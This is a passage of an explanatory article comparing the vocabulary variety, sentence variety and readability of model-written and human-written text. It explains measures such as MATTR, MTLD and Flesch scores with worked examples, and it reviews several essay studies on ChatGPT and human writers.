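# Vocabulary Variety, Sentence Variety and Readability in Model-Written and Human-Written Text

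## How word variety, sentence variety and readability are measured

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers often compare their writing with people's by measuring how many different words a text uses, how varied its sentences are, and how it scores on readability formulas, which estimate difficulty from features such as sentence length. The results look contradictory. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave one essay question to 240 people and four versions of ChatGPT (3.5, 4, o4 mini and 4.5). The ChatGPT essays showed more variety than the human essays on all six of the study's vocabulary measures. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, had six smaller, openly available models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, continue story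 prompts from Reddit. Every model's stories were less varied than the human ones in words, sentence structure and meaning. Whether models appear more or less varied than people depends largely on what each study counted as variety.

### Tokens, types and the type-token ratio

Linguists call every occurrence of a word in a text a token, and every different word a type. Here is a short invented passage:

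> The old boat crossed the river. The river was cold, and the boat was slow. At the estuary a wind kept it from the sea.

The passage has 25 tokens. "The" appears six times, "boat," "river" and "was" twice each, and thirteen other words once each, so there are 17 types. The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of types divided by the number of tokens, or 17/25 = 0.68.

Even this simple count requires deciding when two words are the same. Kendro and colleagues first reduced each word to its dictionary form, so "cross" and "crossed" would be one type. Bestgen's 2024 methodological review, *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, kept the original spellings, so "be" and "was" were two types. A gap of a few hundredths between scores from two studies may reflect only this difference in counting. Comparisons within one study are much safer because they use the same counting rules.

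TTR's bigger problem is that it falls as a text gets longer. Adding the sentence "The sea was cold too" to the passage adds five tokens but only one type, "too," because the other four words have already appeared. The ratio drops from 0.68 to 18/30 = 0.60, even though the writing is no less inventive. Any English text has to keep reusing words like "the" and "was," while new words become rarer as it goes on.

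Heaps' law is a rule of thumb that the number of types V grows with the number of tokens N roughly as V ≈ K × N^β, where K is a constant and β is less than 1. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) gives a fitted β of about 0.595 for a sample of human-written English texts. At that value, doubling the length of a text multiplies its types by 2^0.595, or about 1.51. A text with 120 types in its first 200 words (TTR 0.60) would have about 181 types at 400 words (0.45), 274 at 800 (0.34) and 414 at 1,600 (0.26). If a model writes 400 words where a person writes 200, TTR will make the model's vocabulary look much poorer even when the two have exactly the same habits.

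Some older fixes transform the ratio with a fixed formula. Guiraud's index, for example, is V/√N. Under Heaps' law, this index would be constant only if β were 0.5. At 0.595, it rises by about 7 percent with each doubling of text length, so the bias now favors longer texts. Bestgen tested TTR and three of these transformations on learners' essays, and all four did very badly at giving the same essay the same score at different lengths.

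### MATTR and MTLD

Two repairs have become standard in the comparisons of people and models. Michael Covington and Joe McFall, who published theirs in 2010, used a sliding window. Pick a window length, often 50 words. Compute the TTR of words 1 to 50, then of words 2 to 51, then 3 to 52, and so on to the end, and average all the results. This is the moving-average type-token ratio, MATTR. For a text of N tokens and a window of n, the formula that Bestgen, in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, gives is

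MATTR = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V₍N−n+1₎) / (n × (N − n + 1)),

where Vᵢ is the number of types in the i-th window.

The boat passage is too short for a 50-word window, but it contains 16 overlapping ten-word windows. The first, "The old boat crossed the river the river was cold," has 7 types. The lowest count is 6 ("the river the river was cold and the boat was") and the highest, found in windows near the end, is 10. The 16 counts add up to 131, so MATTR is 131/160, or 0.82. A longer text has more windows, but their length stays the same, which is why Covington (2007), in *MATTR User Manual*, could call the method independent of text length.

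The Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD), which Philip McCarthy and Scott Jarvis described in 2010, is the average number of words a text runs before repetition brings its TTR below a fixed threshold, usually 0.72. MATTR, by contrast, measures TTR over a fixed number of words. The MTLD calculation keeps a running TTR from the first word, and each time the ratio falls below the threshold, it ends the segment and starts a new count. It then divides the number of tokens by the number of segments. A second pass runs backward through the text, and the final score is the average of the two results.

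In the usual version, a segment can't close before its tenth word. The first ten words of the boat passage have 7 types, a ratio of 0.70, so the first segment closes at the tenth word. The other fifteen words have 13 types, a ratio of 0.867, and the passage ends before the ratio falls to 0.72. These words count as a fraction of a segment, based on how far the ratio has fallen from 1 toward the threshold: (1 − 0.867)/(1 − 0.72) = 0.48. The forward score is 25/1.48, or 16.9. Going backward, the ratio stays above 0.72 until the 21st word, where the first segment closes. The last four words add nothing to the segment count because they contain no repeats, so the backward score is 25/1 = 25. The average of the two scores is 21.

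The gap between 16.9 and 25 for the same 25 words comes from the leftover fraction and is a good reason not to use MTLD on very short texts. Bestgen points out that the problem is worst for the most varied texts because they contain the fewest complete segments. For comparison, the human-written texts in Dubois and colleagues' sample averaged an MTLD of about 95.

### What is left of the length problem

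Bestgen tested the corrections for text length on 188 essays by Asian learners of English, averaging 272 tokens, and 223 by European learners, averaging 681. Bestgen shortened each essay in several ways and checked whether its score stayed the same, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Average agreement was nearly always above 0.90 for MATTR and MTLD, with MATTR slightly ahead. Neither measure rose or fell with length, though some essays changed rank.

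A third index, HD-D, did better still. It is the expected TTR of a fixed number of tokens (usually 42) drawn at random from the whole text. The simplest related measure is the chance that two randomly drawn tokens are different types, which for the boat passage is 1 − (6×5 + 3×2×1)/(25×24) = 0.94. Bestgen found that text length had almost no effect on HD-D and recommends it for scoring a text as a whole.

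*Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices* (Kyle and colleagues, 2024) disagrees. It studied learners' spoken English and found that tuned versions of MATTR and MTLD were reliable across text lengths, but D, an older index that HD-D closely tracks, was not. Bestgen argues that findings like this usually come from cutting a text into pieces and comparing the pieces with the whole. A word that appears once in each half is repeated in the whole text but not in either half, so an index that looks at the whole text should change. That seems right, but Bestgen's own tests mostly shorten texts by drawing words at random, and HD-D is itself based on random draws, so its near-perfect results are a bit less impressive than they look.

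The choice between MATTR and HD-D depends mainly on whether a repetition 300 words away should count. At MATTR's usual setting, repeating a word more than 50 words later doesn't affect the score. If an essay's conclusion repeats its introduction almost word for word, the repetition would lower its HD-D score but not its MATTR score.

Researchers also have to choose the window length. Covington's manual suggests 100 words or fewer for detecting repetition, and a window as long as the shortest text for estimating the size of a writer's vocabulary. Bestgen varied the window from 24 to 240 words on the shorter essays and from 40 to 400 on the longer ones, and some essays scored as more varied than others at one setting but less varied at another. This happened with every index that works by sampling or segments, including HD-D. The practical effect looks limited so far, since on the shorter essays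 the correlation between MATTR and the quality ratings only ranged from 0.34 to 0.39. Still, if models and people tend to repeat themselves at different distances, the choice of window could determine which of them looks more varied, and most studies report only one window.

Bestgen also showed in the later paper that MATTR gives less weight to words near the start and end of a text, because they fall into fewer windows. In a five-word text made of one unique word and four copies of another, with a window of three words, MATTR is 0.44 if the unique word is at either end and 0.67 if it is in the middle. In a made-up text of 200 words, moving a block of 48 unique words from the edge to the center nearly doubled the score, from 0.18 to 0.34. Real texts are much less extreme, but in 180 essays by learners of Italian, Bestgen found that words used only once cluster at the ends of some essays and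 in the middle of others.

### Evenness and other features of vocabulary

TTR records how many types there are but not how the tokens are shared out among them. Suppose two texts each have eight tokens and four types. In one, every type occurs twice. In the other, one type occurs five times and the other three once each. Both have a TTR of 0.50. The Shannon index, which comes from information theory and which ecologists also use to describe the mix of species in a habitat, tells them apart:

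H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is each type's share of the tokens and the sum runs over all types. For the even text every p is 0.25 and H = ln 4 = 1.39. For the lopsided one, H = −(0.625 ln 0.625 + 3 × 0.125 ln 0.125) = 1.07.

H also rises with the number of types, so researchers often divide it by its maximum, ln V, to measure evenness alone. The result is 1.00 for the even text and 0.77 for the other. The boat passage has an H of 2.62 and a maximum of 2.83, so its evenness is 0.93.

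Kendro and colleagues used six measures, including MATTR with a 50-word window and an evenness score derived from the Shannon index. Dispersion counts how often a word recurs within 20 words, so a lower score means more variety. Disparity is the average number of words in the text that share a dictionary sense. Volume is the number of tokens, and abundance is the number of types. Because volume and abundance increase with text length, a higher ChatGPT score on either means less than a higher score on MATTR.

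### Measuring sentences

The simplest measure of a sentence is its length. The boat passage has sentences of 6, 9 and 10 words, a mean of 8.3. To measure structure, researchers use a parser, a program that links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. In "The old boat crossed the river," the main verb "crossed" is the root. "Boat" and "river" depend on it, "the" and "old" depend on "boat," and the second "the" depends on "river."

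Dependency length is the distance in words between a word and the word it depends on. The five links in that sentence have lengths 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2, for an average of 1.4. Tree depth is the number of links on the longest path down from the root. Here it is 2 (from "crossed" to "boat" to "the"), though some programs count levels instead of links and would give 3. In "The boat that the old man built crossed the river," "boat" is six words away from "crossed," the average dependency length is 2.6 and the depth is 4. Readers must remember "boat" for longer before they learn what it did.

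Long sentences have room for long links between words, so average link length depends on sentence length, much as TTR depends on text length. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, analyzed opening paragraphs from the *New York Times*. The average link length was 2.37 in sentences of up to ten words and 4.01 in sentences of more than forty. They therefore compared human and model text only among sentences of similar length.

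They also used a score, written Ω, that takes the shape of the tree into account. It asks how close the writer's word order comes to the order that would make the links as short as possible:

Ω = (D_random − D) / (D_random − D_min).

D is the total length of the links, D_random is the total expected if the words were in random order, and D_min is the smallest total the tree allows. For "The old boat crossed the river," D is 7, D_random is 11.67 and D_min is 6, so Ω = 0.82. A perfect arrangement scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. The two measures can disagree because a writer may build complicated trees with long links and still order the words efficiently for trees of that shape.

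Syntactic diversity is how much the structure varies from one sentence to the next, which none of the measures above capture. One way to measure it is to sort the sentences by structure and apply the Shannon index (H) to the counts. For example, over a hundred sentences, a writer who uses ten structures ten times each has an H of 2.30, while a writer who uses one structure 91 times and nine others once each has an H of 0.50.

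Guo and colleagues measured it differently. They replaced each word in the dependency tree with its part of speech (noun, verb and so on), so that vocabulary couldn't affect the result, and then computed a distance between every pair of sentences and averaged:

Diversity = (sum of the distances over all pairs) / (number of pairs).

The distance comes from the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, which starts with each word's label and repeatedly extends it to include the labels of neighboring words in the tree. Each extended label represents a small pattern in the tree, and two sentences are close if they share many of these patterns.

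Both teams used the Stanza parser. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues chose news partly because parsers are accurate on it. Guo and colleagues used Reddit fiction, which is less polished than news, and parsing mistakes there could make human sentences look more varied than they are.

Sentence variety appears to be largely distinct from word variety. Lexical and syntactic diversity had a correlation of only 0.13 across the outputs that Guo and colleagues examined, so evidence of a rich vocabulary is very weak evidence of varied sentences.

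### Readability formulas

Readability formulas are older than any of these measures except TTR. Rudolf Flesch, a writer on plain English, published the reading ease score in 1948. In 1975 J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues refitted it for the US Navy to give an American school grade, using sailors' results on passages from training manuals. Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall's formula, also from 1948, replaces syllable counts with a list of about 3,000 words that at least 80 percent of American fourth-graders knew.

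| Formula | Calculation | A higher score means | Boat passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flesch reading ease | 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word) | easier | 96.9 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59 | harder | 1.8 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.1579 × (percentage of unfamiliar words) + 0.0496 × (words per sentence) + 3.6365 | harder | 4.7 |

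The boat passage has 8.33 words per sentence and 30 syllables in 25 words, or 1.2 per word. Its Flesch reading ease is therefore 206.835 − 8.46 − 101.52 = 96.9, close to the easy end of a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 100. "Estuary" is the only word not on the Dale-Chall list of familiar words, so 4 percent of the words are unfamiliar and the Dale-Chall score is 0.63 + 0.41 + 3.64 = 4.7. A score below 5 corresponds to fourth grade or lower.

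Changing "slow" to "sluggish" doubles the share of unfamiliar words to 8 percent, raises the Dale-Chall score to 5.3 and lowers the Flesch score to 93.5. Dale-Chall scores from different studies may not be comparable, however, because many software packages add the constant 3.6365 only when more than 5 percent of the words are unfamiliar. Under that rule, the original passage scores 1.0, and changing the one word raises the score to 5.3. The two versions of the formula usually agree because most adult prose is well above 5 percent, but they can differ on short, simple texts, which may fall below it.

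The weights in the Flesch formula matter for the comparison with models. Lengthening the average sentence from 15 to 20 words lowers the score by about 5 points, while going from 1.5 to 1.7 syllables per word lowers it by about 17. Text full of words such as "significant" and "opportunity" will therefore score as hard to read even if its sentences are short.

These formulas don't measure variety. Printing the boat passage twice in a row leaves all three scores the same but halves its TTR, to 0.34. Shuffling the words within each sentence doesn't change the scores either, although nobody could read the result. Witte, Lee and colleagues (2025), who built a chatbot to revise conservation guidance, warn in *Generative AI in Heritage Practice* that such formulas can underestimate the difficulty of a passage dense with jargon or cultural references.

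### How models produce the text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. These tokens are the model's own units, often fragments of words, rather than the whole words that linguists call tokens. A base model has been trained only to do this, on a very large body of text. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further to follow requests, often with human ratings of which answers are better. In published studies, "LLM text" may mean text from either kind. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues gave base models from 2023 (LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral) a headline and the first three words of an article to continue. The models that wrote stories for Guo and colleagues were instruction-tuned, as is ChatGPT.

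Decoding settings are the rules for picking a token from the model's probabilities. Suppose that after "The boat was" a model gives "slow" a probability of 0.6, "old" 0.3 and "late" 0.1. Temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the most likely word becomes even more likely, and as T approaches zero the model picks "slow" every time. Top-p keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8, only "slow" and "old" are left. A repetition penalty lowers the chances of any token that has already appeared.

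These settings can determine whether a model scores above or below human writers. Dubois and colleagues tested a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, at several temperatures. Its MTLD was 28 at a temperature of 0.5 and 121 at a temperature of 1, compared with 95 for the human texts. At 1.3 it was above 15,000 because the output was nonsense, so a high diversity score is only meaningful if the text is readable.

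### Variety in one text, variety across texts, and spread

Kendro and colleagues measured within-text diversity, which is how varied the words are inside a single piece of writing. They computed a score for each essay and then compared the averages. Guo and colleagues measured pooled diversity, which is how varied a model's outputs are when taken together. They combined each model's 10,000 outputs per task, drew 40,000 words and short word sequences at random, and computed what share of them were distinct. They didn't use a moving window because it would miss a phrase that recurs across many stories. Within-text diversity can be high while pooled diversity is low, because essays with rich vocabularies can all use the same words.

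Researchers can pool one output from each of many prompts or many outputs from the same prompt, and Guo and colleagues distinguish the two. They did the first, so their study doesn't test whether a model can tell a story in more than one way when given the same prompt repeatedly.

Some pooled measures look like within-text ones. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues report an average TTR over segments of 1,000 tokens, which resembles MATTR. But they first joined all the articles by each writer or model end to end, and they had capped the models' articles at 200 tokens. Each segment of model-written text therefore mixes at least five articles on different subjects, and its score depends partly on how much vocabulary differs between articles. Their MTLD scores may be affected in the same way if they computed MTLD on the joined text.

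Spread is how much a score differs from one text or sentence to the next. Sentences of 18, 20 and 22 words have the same average length as sentences of 5, 15 and 40, but they read very differently. Two groups of writers can likewise have the same average MATTR when one group's essays all score close to the average and the other group's range from repetitive to highly varied. Averages alone hide these differences, so Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues plotted the whole distribution of sentence lengths.

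Variety can be measured within single texts or across a pool of them. A teacher who marks a hundred essays may find them alike even if each is varied in itself. One study found that ChatGPT's essays are more varied than people's, and another found that model-written stories are less varied. Both could be correct, since the first measured single texts and the second a pool. But the first study compared ChatGPT with people recruited online, using an exam question, while the second compared small open models with Reddit hobbyists, using fiction. With so many differences, the two studies can't establish that the choice of measure explains the disagreement, though it could.

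## Essays by people and models answering the same question

When people and models answer the same question, differences in subject or genre can't explain a difference in vocabulary. Kendro and colleagues used a question from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, about whether it is better to have broad knowledge of many subjects or to specialize in one. Answers were supposed to be at least 250 words long and include reasons and examples.

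### One exam question and 360 essays

Kendro and colleagues recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Half spoke English as their first language and half as a second language. Each half included 30 people at each of four levels of education: high school, bachelor's degree, master's degree and doctorate. They then asked each of four ChatGPT models the same question 30 times, using the default temperature and adding a request for "an essay response in prose."

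| Writer | Words | Types | Types per 50 words (MATTR) | Close repetitions (dispersion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 273 | 131 | 38.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 213 | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4 | 543 | 263 | 41.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 207 | 44.2 | 5.8 |
| o4 mini | 501 | 313 | 45.0 | 4.8 |

The article defines MATTR as an average ratio, which can't exceed 1, but reports scores between 33 and 46. These appear to be the average number of different words (types) in each 50-word window. If so, people averaged 38.49 and ChatGPT 42.99, or ratios of 0.77 and 0.86. A typical 50-word stretch therefore contained 11 or 12 repeats in a human essay and 7 in a ChatGPT essay.

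That gap is about 2.4 times the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how far they typically fall from their average. Kendro and colleagues report effect sizes as partial eta squared, which here is the share of the variation among essays associated with whether a person or ChatGPT wrote them. It was 0.57 for MATTR, 0.61 for dispersion, 0.45 for evenness and only 0.13 for disparity, which measures how many words in a text share a meaning. The values for the number of words (0.71) and the number of types (0.74) were higher, but they mostly reflect the length of ChatGPT's essays.

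The researchers also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into groups, on the four measures other than word and type counts. It correctly labeled 70 of 72 essays held back from training.

The two newer models differed more from people than the two older ones did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used about 3 more types per window than people did, GPT-4.5 nearly 6 more and o4 mini 6.5 more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 didn't differ significantly from each other on any of the four measures, so the increase looks more like a single step than a steady trend. These results are limited evidence about later models, because all four models come from OpenAI and the newest dates from April 2025. o4 mini also differs from the others in kind as well as age, because OpenAI trained it to reason at length before it answers.

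The eight human groups, by contrast, were almost identical. Their average MATTR scores all fell between 38.3 and 38.7, and native speakers with doctorates scored no higher than native speakers who had finished only high school. A classifier trained to predict a writer's education from the four measures was right 25.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. For first language, accuracy was slightly below the 50 percent expected by chance.

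Kendro and colleagues had expected differences, since several earlier studies had found that vocabulary variety rises with education. They suggest that a question anyone can answer from general knowledge may have given the better-educated writers little chance to use a wider vocabulary. ChatGPT's essays were more varied than the essays people wrote for this task, but if this explanation is right, some of those people may be able to write with much more variety than they did here.

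### Length, effort and hidden AI use

ChatGPT's essays averaged 466 words and the human essays 273, but length doesn't explain the gap in variety. GPT-4.5 came closest to the human length, with 207 types in 350 words. Under Heaps' law, with β at 0.595, the human essays would have reached only about 152 types at 350 words. Among the models, GPT-4 wrote the longest essays and GPT-4.5 the shortest, yet GPT-4.5 had the higher MATTR.

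Low effort by the participants is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. Everyone received the same payment, and Kendro and colleagues acknowledge that some may have hurried. The question asked for at least 250 words and the participants' essays averaged 273, which is consistent with hurrying. Citing earlier work, the researchers also note that people who spend longer on a text may use more varied vocabulary. A bonus for the best essays, or a minimum writing time, would have tested whether the gap shrinks when people try harder.

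Some of the "human" essays may also have come from a chatbot, and the 2025 article describes no check for this. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34 percent of people surveyed on a popular platform for research participants said they had used a language model to help them answer open-ended questions. Telling participants not to do so may not be enough. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) told Prolific participants not to use outside models and still found pasted text that very probably came from such models.

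Hidden AI use would normally pull the human averages toward the models', making the reported gap smaller than the true one. The classifier results suggest that few people pasted in whole essays from ChatGPT. If a third of them had, those essays should have looked like the models', but the classifier mistook only one of the 46 human essays in its test for a model's. It could have missed lighter help, such as asking a chatbot for ideas or corrections.

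Using only one question is a more serious limit. Every answer has to mention knowledge, subjects and specializing, and writers who stick to those words will repeat themselves. A question that invites a story might produce a smaller gap or none. Asking a model the same question 30 times gives a precise average for that question but no information about others. The journal version, *Do Large Language Models Produce Texts With "Human-Like" Lexical Diversity?* (2026), narrows the conclusion to ChatGPT's responses to "the target argumentative essay prompt."

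### Supervised students and GPT-4 Turbo

Fredrick and Craven's *Lexical diversity, syntactic complexity, and readability* (2025) avoids two of these problems. Its 50 human essays came from university students in the United Arab Emirates, most of whom spoke Arabic or Urdu as a first language. The students wrote in class under supervision, with 10 minutes to plan and 30 to write, which left little opportunity to use AI. In December 2024 the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-4 Turbo and told it to match the students' average length. They submitted each prompt five times and averaged the scores.

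| Measure | Students | GPT-4 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type-token ratio | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| MTLD | 66.6 | 118 |
| Words per T-unit | 23.6 | 15.9 |
| Dependent clauses per T-unit | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 12.1 | 16.6 |
| Gunning-Fog index | 14.2 | 20.1 |

ChatGPT's vocabulary was again more varied, this time with similar lengths.

Whether the students or ChatGPT wrote more complex sentences depends on whether complexity is measured by length or by embedded clauses. The students wrote longer T-units (a T-unit is a main clause plus any clauses that depend on it), but Fredrick and Craven attribute much of that length to run-on sentences, weak punctuation and strings of clauses joined by "and," "but" or "so." ChatGPT's T-units were shorter but contained more embedded clauses.

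ChatGPT's essays scored as much harder to read than the students' essays on both Flesch-Kincaid and Gunning-Fog, two formulas that estimate the years of schooling a reader needs. On Flesch-Kincaid, the students' essays scored at about the level of the end of high school, and ChatGPT's at about the end of a four-year college degree. Gunning-Fog uses sentence length and the share of long words.

Word length must account for most of the Flesch-Kincaid gap. The formula adds 0.39 of a grade for each extra word per sentence, so sentence length alone could produce the 4.5-grade difference only if ChatGPT's sentences averaged over 11 words longer than the students'. Its T-units were nearly 8 words shorter. If every sentence had contained exactly one T-unit, the scores would imply about 2.2 syllables per word for ChatGPT and 1.6 for the students. The real figures are probably a little lower because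 some sentences contain several T-units. The difference in syllables per word would still be large unless ChatGPT put many more T-units in each sentence than the students did.

Fredrick and Craven chose not to survey readers, so their data can't support their further claim that the student essays communicated better.

*A stylometric machine learning framework for authorship attribution* (2026) also found a more varied vocabulary in ChatGPT's writing. It compares 30 short story adaptations by students of German with 30 by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT stories had a TTR of 0.74 and the students' 0.58, even though the ChatGPT stories were longer, which should have lowered their TTR. ChatGPT also wrote longer sentences, averaging 21.4 words to the students' 14.8, whereas its sentences looked shorter in the earlier study. That study measured T-units instead of sentences and used a different writing task.

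### The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

Early versions of ChatGPT did not always outperform human writers. *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023) took 90 topics, with one student essay on each, from an online forum where high school students post drafts for feedback. The researchers then asked the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to each write one essay on every topic. They requested only 200 words because ChatGPT tended to exceed the requested length. Its essays averaged about 250 words, and the students' averaged 339.

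The students had an average MTLD of 95.7, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 and 108.9 for GPT-4. The two models differed more from each other than either did from the students. Kendro and colleagues describe a similar pattern in two other studies they review. In *Playing with words* (Reviriego, Conde and colleagues, 2023), which included answers to TOEFL prompts, the older model tended to score below people and the newer one above. Wen and Laporte's 2025 study of personal narratives had the same result.

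Yet in Kendro and colleagues' own experiment, GPT-3.5 scored above every human group on vocabulary variety and about level with GPT-4. Several differences between the studies could explain why Herbold and colleagues found otherwise. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 more than once, so the two studies may have tested different versions. Herbold and colleagues measured variety with MTLD, and Kendro and colleagues used MATTR. The forum students in Herbold's study had sought feedback from native speakers, and Herbold and colleagues think the students' essays were probably above average for non-native writers, while Kendro's Prolific participants had little reason to polish theirs. The available data don't show which of these differences mattered, so the finding that GPT-3.5 was less varied than people should be limited to the forum essays and the March 2023 model.

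Herbold and colleagues also asked 111 German teachers to rate the essays without telling them who had written which. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average overall rating was 3.69 for the students, 4.36 for GPT-3.5 and 4.68 for GPT-4. For vocabulary and the linking of ideas, the teachers gave GPT-3.5 an average of 4.41 and the students 3.78, even though GPT-3.5's vocabulary was less varied by MTLD. Across all the essays, MTLD correlated only 0.12 with that rating, so the teachers were mostly rewarding something other than varied vocabulary.

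### How alike the essays are to one another

The scores so far describe one essay at a time, but Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, compared pools of essays. They took one human and one model essay on each of 826 topics from a collection that Gehring and Paaßen (2025) assembled in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*. All the human essays predate ChatGPT. The model essays in the collection come from GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70b, both released in 2024.

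Su and colleagues compared the essays using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. One network represented what an essay was about, and another represented its style, with as little influence from the subject as possible. The average distance between essays in meaning was almost the same for the human essays (0.825) and the models' (0.824). In style, the human essays were about four times as far apart on average (0.348) as the models' (0.089).

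They also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different items a pool contains. A pool of identical texts scores 1, and a pool of texts with nothing in common scores the number of texts in it. The human essays scored 89.0 for meaning and 3.3 for style, while the model essays scored 83.8 and 1.57. The meaning and style scores come from different networks, so only the comparison between people and models is informative.

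The near tie on meaning could be due to the topics alone, because each pool contains one essay per topic. An essay about newspapers will differ in meaning from one about school sports no matter who writes it. To find out whether models have as many different things to say as people do, researchers would need many essays on the same topic. Gehring and Paaßen needed five essays on each question for part of their collection. Asking a model the same question repeatedly produced very similar essays, so they had a model paraphrase the question four times.

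The style result is more convincing because the people and models wrote on the same topics. Still, hundreds of people wrote the human essays, while at most two models wrote the others. About half the human essays came from learners posting on an essay forum, and nearly all the rest came from students at British universities writing for courses in 35 disciplines. These groups are so different that their combined essays would vary in style even if the writers within each group were similar. Learners' mistakes may add to the variation. A fairer test of whether a model is unusually uniform would compare its essays with hundreds written by one person.

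Comparing hundreds of people with one or two models is the right test when a whole class uses the same chatbot, because the essays then come from one source. The same applies to Kendro and colleagues' data, in which MATTR scores varied much less among each model's 30 essays than among those by any group of 30 people. The standard deviation was 0.6 to 0.8 for each model and 1.6 to 2.1 for each human group.

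Herbold and colleagues noticed that every ChatGPT essay began its final section with "In conclusion," and that nearly all opened with a general statement that reused words from the topic. The students followed the same essay plan more loosely. Because these similarities are between essays, they would not lower the MTLD of any single essay.

Pooled vocabulary also suggests that model answers are more alike, at least for the earliest ChatGPT. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) compares people's and ChatGPT's answers to the same questions in English and Chinese. The human answers together contained more distinct words (types) even though they were shorter, and shorter text normally contains fewer. In Herbold and colleagues' study, the ChatGPT of that period was also less varied within single essays, so these results don't prove that within-text and pooled diversity moved in opposite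 directions.

Two larger studies examined writing done with AI. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) analyzed 6,875 essays written by people alone, by AI alone or by people with AI under three prompting strategies. They found that large gains in quality came with more similar structures. In a preprint on the weakening link between words and ideas, Johnson, Duckworth, Green and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The words became more varied and the ideas less varied, both within and between essays. Applicants may have changed in other ways over those years, but using AI had the same effect in the team's three controlled experiments.

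That explains how a richer vocabulary can coexist with greater sameness better than the comparison by Su and colleagues does. It also suggests that the tie they found on meaning might not hold if many writers answered the same question.

### Choosing the human baseline

The choice of people can change the result as much as the choice of model. Fredrick and Craven's supervised students had an average MTLD of 66.6, while Herbold and colleagues' forum students averaged 95.7. Both groups were non-native speakers writing essays in English, yet they differed more from each other than the forum students did from either version of ChatGPT. Differences in software may explain part of the gap. Herbold and colleagues found GPT-3.5 less varied than their students, but they would have found it more varied if those students had scored 66.6.

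*ArguGPT* (2023) shows the same effect within one study, though it measures how uncommon the words are, not how varied. It compares essays by low-, medium- and high-scoring human writers with essays by seven GPT models. On one index of uncommon verbs, the three human groups scored 0.50, 0.61 and 1.51, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.97. The model scored well above the low and medium groups and well below the high group. A comparison with only the human average, 0.87, would have shown the model slightly ahead.

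Kendro and colleagues found that education and first language made no difference to their human groups' scores. But all eight groups answered the same easy question on the same website for the same flat payment, so the study didn't test whether writers' reasons for writing matter. The results therefore don't show that the choice of human baseline hardly matters, because a doctoral graduate might score differently on an essay that affected their reputation.

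Each kind of human baseline has a weakness. Paid volunteers can answer the same question as the model, but they may hurry or use AI. Supervised students almost certainly write their own essays, but under time pressure and, in Fredrick and Craven's study, in a second language. Essays from before November 2022 can't contain ChatGPT's writing, but models may have seen them in training. Herbold and colleagues considered this possibility for the forum essays and reported that ChatGPT's essays didn't resemble them at all.

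Professional writing may not score higher than student writing on vocabulary variety. The *New York Times* articles in Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues' study had an MTLD of 96.5, almost the same as the forum students' essays, though the comparison is rough because the genres differ and the researchers counted types differently. GPT-4's 108.9 and GPT-4 Turbo's 118 are higher than all of these human averages, but few readers would conclude that the models write better than the newspaper's reporters, which is a reason not to treat MTLD as a measure of writing skill.

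The right baseline depends on the study's purpose. A teacher who wants to know whether ChatGPT's essays would stand out in a class needs essays by students at the same level, written under the same conditions. Researchers who want to find the limits of model-written prose need essays by skilled writers who have time to revise and a reason to care about the result. No professional writers answered the essay questions in the studies by Kendro and colleagues, Fredrick and Craven, or Herbold and colleagues.

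## Large collections covering many kinds of text

In most of the essay studies, ChatGPT used a more varied vocabulary than people did, but research on a wider range of texts has mostly found the opposite. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) reviewed 44 articles that compare model-written and human-written text in genres such as scientific papers, news, essays and reviews. Seven of the articles found less varied vocabulary in the model-written text, and two found more varied vocabulary.

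That count is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 44 articles, 25 used GPT-3.5, only 15 used models from more than one family, and only nine used more than one prompt. The count leaves out the mixed result from Herbold and colleagues, in which students scored above GPT-3.5 but below GPT-4. Terčon and Dobrovoljc mention that result only where they compare models with one another.

The seven articles also measured different things. At least two measured vocabulary across many texts at once. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues joined news articles end to end, and *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* counted the distinct words in all the answers together. One group of texts can have more varied vocabulary than another when pooled but less within each text, so counting the studies on each side can't settle the question.

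### Type-token ratios in the RAID collection

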